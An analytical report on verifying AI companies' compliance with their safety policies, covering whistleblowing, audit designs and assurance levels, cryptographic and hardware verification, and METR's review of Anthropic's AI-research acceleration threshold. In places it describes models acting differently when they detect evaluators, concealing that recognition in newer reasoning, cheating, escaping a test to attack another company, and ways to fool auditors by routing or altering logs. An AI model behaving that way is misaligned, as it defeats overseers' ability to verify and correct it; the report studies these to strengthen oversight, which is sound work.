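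AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. But it says the policy doesn't explicitly commit OpenAI to the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or yearly notices of rights that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide them anyway.

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated in March 2026. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that AIWI says were not yet public. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies as of January 2026. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave eight companies scores out of ten. Google came first with 4.9, just ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic,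 while xAI scored 1.0.

### Why people still keep quiet

Employees can lose a lot of money by speaking up, even without a clause that takes back shares they have earned. Transformer notes in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and they would then lose future payouts. OpenAI promises not to retaliate, but AIWI doubts that the promise gives staff any protection they could enforce in court beyond what the law already guarantees.

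Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will draw their own conclusions. Koch leads AIWI, so this is a campaigner's view, but the argument doesn't depend on who is right about the firing. The objections described in the paper don't appear to concern the Preparedness Framework.

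Reporting a problem internally can be risky too. The Supreme Court has ruled that the strong whistleblower protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, don't cover people who complain to their employer but not to the SEC. AIWI cites research finding that internal reporters account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That may just reflect how many people go to their employer first, so it doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator.

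Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear, for example, whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government beforehand that a test could let a model escape and attack another company. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

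Confidentiality terms affect what people say as well as whether they speak. OpenAI counts leaks to the media as misconduct, and Kokotajlo remained bound by the agreement he signed when he joined. Someone who resigns can publicly warn that AI might kill everyone, but could face a lawsuit for describing the meeting at which a manager waived a test. So we should expect vague public warnings even from people who know of a specific breach. The lack of named breaches in these accounts is only weak evidence that companies kept their promises, particularly since anyone who reported one to a regulator may have done so privately.

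## How would an independent check of compliance work?

Employees who know that their company broke a safety policy may be afraid or legally unable to say so. A company can avoid relying on those employees by inviting outsiders to inspect its records and report what they find. These outsiders could settle open disputes, such as those over Google's tests of Deep Think and Anthropic's security for Claude Opus 4.

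In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the September accord behind it doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both questions open. A company could therefore keep the pledge either by letting specialists search its logs for a year or by showing an accountant a few documents.

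### Six decisions in a compliance review

A compliance review checks whether a company followed its own safety policy. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) divide the design of a review into six decisions and suggest three options for each.

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and experts in several technical fields |
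| What they may see | Documents on how the company is supposed to govern itself | Also internal procedures and reports, and interviews with staff | Also daily communications, system logs and the models |
| How they judge compliance | Grade the policy's text as it stands | Turn key commitments into a short list of checks | Turn the commitments into an extensive list of checks |
| What the company discloses | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, and a summary to customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary to the public, and detailed results to those other groups |
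| How findings affect decisions | The company delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
| When reviews happen | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit the accounts of almost all large companies. They are used to checking compliance and handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. METR and similar organizations know the models well but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. The more ambitious option therefore pairs a Big Four firm with one of these organizations. A law firm could also do the work and would be good at interviewing staff. Attorney-client privilege could protect what it learned, though this might serve the company more than the public.

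The reviewers' level of access probably matters most. An organization chart can show that a committee has to approve each release. Reviewers need the approval emails to confirm that the committee approved a particular model before launch, and interviews to find out whether its members had time to read the test results. A minimalist review relies on documents like the chart, so reviewers could clear a company while learning very little about any actual release.

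The pressures that keep whistleblowers quiet could also make staff hold back in interviews with reviewers. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and anonymous surveys, and cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

Reviewers can judge compliance by breaking a broad promise into "controls", specific measures that the company either has or hasn't put in place. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. Its controls might include assigning two named employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter, and meeting after each release. Reviewers would check a random sample of these controls.

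Controls might have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to decide in advance whether its misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy. But companies usually write their own controls or hire a firm to write them. OpenAI could have written its preferred reading into the controls, and reviewers would then have confirmed that it followed its own interpretation. If companies published their controls with their policies, outsiders could object before a release.

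The minimalist approach to disclosure resembles the nuclear industry's, where the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews confidential but a power plant can announce that it had one. An AI company could make the same announcement after a terrible review, so it would be almost useless to someone trying to judge the company.

None of the three options lets the reviewers stop a release. The company decides beforehand which actions it would delay and which areas are "key", and it can choose to act only on the findings it accepts. Homewood and colleagues considered requiring companies to wait until they complied in every area, but left this requirement out of even the comprehensive option. That was probably sensible, because a lapse as small as Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing its tests could otherwise hold up a launch.

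Annual reviews are standard in many industries, but AI companies revise their policies so often that reviewers would have to match each decision to the version in force when it was made. Staff may also follow the rules more carefully when a review is due. Tying reviews to major releases would encourage that extra care when it matters most, but companies would resist because a review could delay the launch. An annual review plus a short check before the riskiest releases might be a good compromise.

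Companies can mix the options, but some combinations waste money. There is little point in hiring AI specialists to read organization charts.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider check, in which auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using non-public information, and would also compare its practices with the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended AI behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

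Some advocates of independent audits want to audit companies rather than single models because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company. Its staff may be using a riskier model internally, or the company may relax a filter after the auditors leave. A model that is safe in a chat window may cause harm once it can use other software. And a company may defend its public service well but store its model weights on a poorly protected server.

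An audit of OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the danger that led to the Hugging Face breach, because the breach began in an internal test. Auditors therefore need to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could conclude | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
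|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months. They can query several versions of one system and see some internal information. | They found no glaring problems in that system, assuming the company told the truth. | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months. They get partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, and interviews across the company. | The company followed its procedures in the areas they sampled. | Problems elsewhere, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
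| AAL-3 (high) | Several years. They get full access to all models and can examine any process or decision. | The company has very probably not hidden a major training run or a serious safety gap. | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous. Several independent teams get tamper-evident records and make unannounced inspections. | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it has tried hard to cheat. | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

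Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Resolving most of the compliance disputes described earlier would require an AAL-2 audit, because auditors at AAL-1 largely take the company's word that staff followed the policy.

In January 2026 the best outside assessments reached AAL-1, and most outside testers had no more access than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by about mid-2026, and that with heavy investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Some reviewers have had deeper access since January, so the best current practice is probably AAL-1 with some elements of AAL-2.

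In September, Amodei proposed going further. Outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and could publish their findings, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* If the arrangement lasted for years and covered the whole company, it would be a step toward AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditors publish. This is good for safety, but it means that even a thorough audit could leave readers with too good an impression. To judge whether a policy governed a company's decisions, readers need to know which problems the auditors originally found as well as which ones remained at the end.

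### An example: is the tested model the one customers use?

If a company says that customers are using the same model its staff tested in March, with the safeguards described in its system card, auditors first have to decide what "the same" means. The company may have kept the same weights but changed the model's standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can use, or the rules for sending some requests to a cheaper model. Such changes can greatly affect the model's behavior. For example, one short instruction made Grok 4 Fast lie much less often.

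The version a company tests may also differ from the one it releases for an innocent reason. Companies often test for dangerous abilities on a version that hardly ever refuses requests and that customers never receive. The auditors would have to confirm that this version and the public one came from the same underlying model, and that the public one didn't gain new abilities in later training.

They could then collect four kinds of evidence.

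| Evidence | What auditors would check | What a dishonest company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Records of tests, release approvals, model versions and changes to settings | Whether the test report, the approval and the live service all refer to the same version | Leave a version off the list, or write records after the event |
| Separate interviews with testers, launch engineers and the staff who monitor the filters | Whether their accounts agree on what the company tested and what changed later | Coach the staff, or hide a project from most of them |
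| Logs of training, deployment, filters and the routing of requests | Which versions answered customers, and whether the filters were on | Alter the logs, or run a separate service without any |
| Tests on the live service, including requests that the filters should block | Whether it behaves like the copy that the auditors examined | Recognize the auditors' accounts and send them to a safer version |

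The auditors should choose which dates and versions to sample, and should run some tests through ordinary customer accounts that the company can't link to them. If the company has no good reason for refusing to hand over its logs, the auditors should count the refusal against it. Financial auditors do something similar when a client withholds evidence.

To compare the live model with the audited copy, auditors would have to look at patterns across many answers, because frontier models don't always give the same answer to the same question (Frontier Model Forum, *Third-Party Assessments*, 2025). This may reveal a large change in the weights, but researchers don't yet know how reliable the method is, and they have done little work on detecting changed instructions or filters.

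Sampling can miss violations that affect only certain customers. Suppose a company sends a random 1 percent of requests to a version of its model without filters. Auditors who make 300 requests have about a 95 percent chance of reaching that version at least once, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. But if the company gives the unfiltered version to only one customer, the auditors could make a million requests from other accounts and never find it.

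The model may also behave differently for auditors, even if the company is honest. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behavior to who seems to be asking. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

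At AAL-2, the auditors could reasonably conclude that the ordinary accounts they sampled reached the tested model with its filters on. They couldn't be sure that every customer's account did, or that the sampled accounts still would a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse if those conditions change.

### Technical tools that replace trust

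AI auditors may need evidence from model weights that a company wants to keep secret, a problem similar to the one arms inspectors have long faced with military secrets. Four technical tools could let a company prove some of its claims while revealing less.

The simplest way to check that a company is running the same model it tested is a cryptographic commitment. On the day of the tests, the company runs its weights file through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single number in the weights would produce a different string, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make another file that produces the same one. Auditors who later gain access to the live servers can repeat the calculation and compare the two strings. The company should commit to its filters and standing instructions in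 the same way. Harmless changes, such as compressing the weights to make the model run faster, would also alter the string, so the company would have to publish and explain the new one.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. A company could use one to show that a particular answer came from the model weights it had committed to, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Brundage and colleagues say such proofs could remove the need for a trusted auditor, but this is true only for the exact statement proved. Someone still has to decide which statements matter, and a proof of where an answer came from doesn't show that the answer is harmless.

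Secure hardware attestation can show what a machine is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a report on the software it has loaded. Auditors check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the loaded software also checks the fingerprints of the weights and filters, the report can link the software, weights and filters to that machine. It doesn't cover machines the auditors don't know about.

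Accounting for computing power helps with that last problem by limiting how much of it a company could be hiding. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which can do 216 million chip-hours of work in 90 days. If auditors can match 97 percent of this to known jobs, about 6.5 million chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to 3,000 chips running the whole time. That would rule out a secret training run needing 50 million chip-hours on those chips, but not a much smaller job, such as retraining an existing model to ignore its safeguards.

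| Tool | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | A file is identical to the one the company committed to earlier | That customers are using that file, or that it is safe | Very low | The mathematics is mature, but companies would have to build it into their releases |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation with the committed model produced a particular answer | That the answer is safe, or that other answers came from the same model | Much more computing than producing the answer alone | Research stage, and too inefficient for frontier models at scale |
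| Secure hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded particular software | What other machines are running, or that nobody has tampered with the chip | Suitable chips and substantial engineering | The chips exist, but a related pilot covered only small systems |
| Accounting for computing power | How much of the declared computing power went to known jobs | What undeclared chips did, or that small jobs were harmless | Detailed records and staff time, and more for tamper-resistant versions | Auditors can inspect records now, but reliable proof is still in development |

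In the pilot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure areas of NVIDIA chips to run evaluations that protected both the model and the test questions. The pilot didn't show that a company could attest to everything it serves to customers. Most of these judgments about readiness date from January 2026, but the field still looked young in May. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met that month to discuss which technical foundations could provide evidence about AI systems.

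In the earlier example, the company could commit to the tested weights and filters, use attestation to show that its declared servers run them, and account for its computing power to limit what undeclared jobs could do. An employee could still carry the weights out on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues therefore also recommend simpler measures, including rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing or theft.

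### Objections, and lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditors inspect confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Financial auditing is the best precedent for auditing AI companies, but it has had some serious failures.

AI companies worry that reviewers will leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many outsiders had access. Companies can reduce the risk by making reviewers read sensitive documents on site, recording every file they open, and dividing the secrets among them so that no one reviewer sees them all.

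Secrecy also gives companies a reason to censor reports. Amodei said that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, proprietary or legally privileged information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving any such right meant "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, since publishing a way to steal model weights would make no one safer. A better safeguard is for the auditors to confirm publicly that the redacted version is fair, and for an arbitrator to settle disputes over what to remove.

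The more serious problem is that auditors depend financially on the companies they judge. Brundage and colleagues cite the scandals at Enron and Wirecard to warn about auditors relying on a few large clients. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. If a specialist firm earned equal fees from the six companies in the White House agreement and had no other clients, each would provide about 17 percent of its fees, so all six would exceed even the 15 percent limit.

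Auditors can also depend on a company for the resources to investigate. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 worth of AI processing credits that OpenAI paid for. A company that pays for an investigation may be able to limit it by paying less, though this case doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

Campaigners for audits have connections to the industry too. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI's $7.5 million in funding came partly from AI company employees. This is a conflict of interest, though a much smaller one than funding from the companies themselves would be.

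Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, and that people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a company it audits. They say fees must not depend on the findings, and they call for urgent research into ways to stop companies paying their auditors directly. They also propose an oversight body like the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron. It could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

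Chiodo worries that auditors who work inside a company will go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends there and become reluctant to criticize them. Outside inspectors work inside American nuclear plants and large banks, but they answer to a government agency. An AI evaluator whose desk, access and next contract depend on the company would be in a weaker position. Rotating the evaluators and having another organization assign them would help protect their independence.

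Qualified people are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, said in August 2025 that few organizations could do rigorous and secure assessments. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Money is less of an obstacle, since a million dollars is very little to a leading AI company. The December agreement could temporarily worsen the shortage, because six companies must hire from the same small pool by the same date. Accounting firms could supply some of the staff, and Brundage and colleagues suggest also training academic researchers.

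Finally, a company could pass a review because its policy promises almost nothing. The comparison with financial auditing is weakest here, because accountants check a company's accounts against standards that other people wrote, while compliance reviewers use a policy that the company wrote and can rewrite. The wider audit partly solves this by also comparing companies with the law and industry practice, but frontier AI does not yet have a set of criteria that is both accepted and detailed enough.

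The public may also read too much into a clean result. People often assume that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less, and they could similarly take "compliant" to mean "safe". Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out commitments that need clearer definitions. Reviewers could go further and publish a count, such as "kept 12 commitments, broke 1, and wrote 20 that were too vague to check". Readers would learn far more from that than from "no major breaches found".

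## What have outside reviewers with inside access found?

METR, the nonprofit that proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, has since reviewed several AI companies using their non-public information. It has mostly asked whether a model was dangerous, or whether a company had made a good argument that it wasn't. Answering these questions doesn't show whether the company followed its safety policy. In the seven reviews below, METR reached a judgment about a threshold in a company's policy only once, and it never checked a whole policy.

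| Published | What METR examined | Inside information | Did METR judge compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Risks from OpenAI's GPT-5 | The model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | No |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts and other internal material | No |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | No |
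| Spring 2026 | AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models, their reasoning, and evidence about controls | No |
| May 2026 | The section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report | Non-public evidence behind the report | No |
| November 2026 | The same section of Anthropic's August risk report | The private version, and extensive internal data | In part: whether models had crossed a threshold |
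| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Not directly |

The UK AI Security Institute also tested a product, and broke through OpenAI's filters in about ten hours. This showed how strong the filters were, but not whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Anthropic does have an outside reviewer check its compliance every year, but it limits the review to procedure.

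### What METR's earlier reviews changed

OpenAI's checklist answers were meant to show that METR could trust its test results on GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made its testers more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading. An automated search of the model's reasoning also suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although it found many cases of the model cheating. A checklist is an easy way to learn about a company's practices, but it relies on the company to answer honestly.

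Anthropic went further that autumn. It had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and it gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said this was much closer to the scrutiny it wanted for AI companies, but warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

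The next two reviews led to revisions. METR read the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly.

The reviewers were much harder on the February risk report, in which Anthropic assessed the danger from automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also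 overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

In an updated version of this review, METR noted that the risk report depended heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

These reviews improved what Anthropic published, which is useful because outsiders rely on those documents. However, a company can correct a report without changing its models or safeguards.

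In METR's spring review of four companies, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could be published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. A company's veto does less harm when the reviewer can disclose whether it mattered. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to more of its training and testing.

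### What Anthropic said in public and in private

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, in mid-August 2026. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Anthropic's best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show further improvement.

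Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap could be a more direct compliance problem than anything METR reported, because Anthropic's policy promises protection against that kind of misuse. Whether it was a breach depends on what the filters missed. The disclosure counts in the company's favor, but the eleven months the failure went unnoticed also suggest that Anthropic may have promised more than it can reliably deliver.

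In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring, provided the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst. METR was able to check one part of the report for such omissions.

Anthropic said in the report that Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it also said that AI assistance was significantly speeding up its research, though it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

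The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it to define its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the July 2026 version of the test, which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
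- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the private version of the August report, Anthropic was less sure that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just under two and more likely to be too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR worked through the private numbers, one leading indicator came out at 1.97. METR thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

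The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but it suggested to readers that the measurement was on the safe side of the threshold. Anthropic could not really tell which side it was on, because a difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any figure of this kind.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are consistent, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. On compliance, however, METR said only that Anthropic might have been wrong.

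### How METR measured the acceleration

METR did this review as part of a larger investigation. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it with inside access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyze the data.

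*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented" and saying that it included training metrics, scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. The arrangement had several elements of an AAL-2 audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

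The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before, so a year's gain at the new rate would previously have taken nearly two years.

| Way of estimating the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
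| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The dates of the models made a large difference. METR placed unreleased models on the timeline by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which allowed a comparison with public models that outsiders could not have made. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, someone can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

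METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a simpler and stronger claim than METR's.

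None of these figures shows that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The confidence interval implies a roughly even chance that the ratio exceeded two, and the index may not have been the right measure, since the policy refers to overall capabilities while METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks. METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping somewhat, which would make the measured acceleration too small. But if progress had been faster than average for some sustained part of an earlier period, the policy's baseline would be higher and the acceleration smaller.

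METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is too little if AI's contribution has to reach a factor of two by itself, but it may be enough if AI only has to be a plausible explanation for most of the increase. Cotra's summary suggests the second reading.

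Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to the same post, if computing power and better algorithms had contributed equally to progress in capabilities, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers would have to improve algorithms three times as fast to double the overall pace. Computing power would still contribute one unit of progress, but algorithms would contribute three instead of one, raising the total from two to four.

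Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and researchers get no extra computing power for experiments, the productivity of their labor must increase by the square of the improvement in algorithms. Cotra uses a two- to threefold improvement, which requires labor to become about four to nine times as productive. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

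Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. This agrees with METR's finding but is weak support for it, because METR had told Anthropic in May not to rely on what staff reported in a survey. METR's finding is a little more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

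Anthropic said it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, and perhaps a stronger one than ordinary commercial secrecy, since publishing a faster way to train models could increase the danger METR was investigating. Removing the information also protects Anthropic's lead. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

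According to Cotra, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI was responsible for most of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that it also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Outsiders can therefore examine the evidence for how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but they have to trust METR about why, which is the second part of the policy's test. The missing evidence might not have settled that question anyway. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

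Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if there would otherwise be no report. He also supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full evidence. A less drastic option would be to let a second group of reviewers read the unredacted report and say whether they agreed with METR, without publishing anything that would help a rival.

### Anthropic declares that it has met the threshold

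Anthropic changed its public position in early November, while it was preparing to sell shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported on November 3 that the company had added text on AI safety to its stock market filing. Cotra quotes the filing's statement to investors that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
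|---|---|
| Mid-August | Anthropic says publicly that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research. In private, it calls this plausible. |
| October 29 | METR finishes its work with inside access. |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it may soon meet the threshold. |
| November 5 | METR publishes its estimate of about two times, and says Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold by July 15. |
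| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold. |

In its declaration, Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because its test covers progress the company "expects" as well as progress it observes. But Anthropic could have relied on expected progress in August too, when one indicator was at 1.97 and its models were still improving. New data may have made it more confident by November. Mowshowitz notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

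The order of events suggests that METR's report may have prompted the declaration. Anthropic must have seen the report before November 5 to redact it, so even the cautious language in the early November filing could have been a response to METR. Securities law is another possible cause. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of a share offering, and Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the filing to match what METR was about to publish.

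If METR was right about July 15, Anthropic recognized the threshold crossing 118 days late. This probably had little practical effect. Crossing the threshold can trigger an outside review of a risk report, and METR reviewed the August report anyway, though it published its findings almost three months after Anthropic's. The policy's promises to delay development probably didn't apply, because they don't cover a close race.

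### Testing the four explanations

The table below compares each piece of evidence with the four explanations for a safety policy. It covers only Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Evidence | Governing | Fair-weather | For show | Overreaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave METR the private report and internal data | Fits well | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits well |
| Its public wording in August was firmer than its private view | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits well | Fits |
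| It redacted most of the key evidence | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It declared the threshold met in November | Fits well | Fits well | Fits | Fits well |

The redactions attracted the most criticism, but they help least in telling which explanation is right, because any company with valuable secrets would have removed much of the same material.

Anthropic's openness with METR is the best evidence that this part of the policy isn't just for show. Anthropic gave METR the document that made its public statement look too confident, and let METR say how much Anthropic had redacted. A company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to do either, since it could have hired a friendlier reviewer or given METR only the public version.

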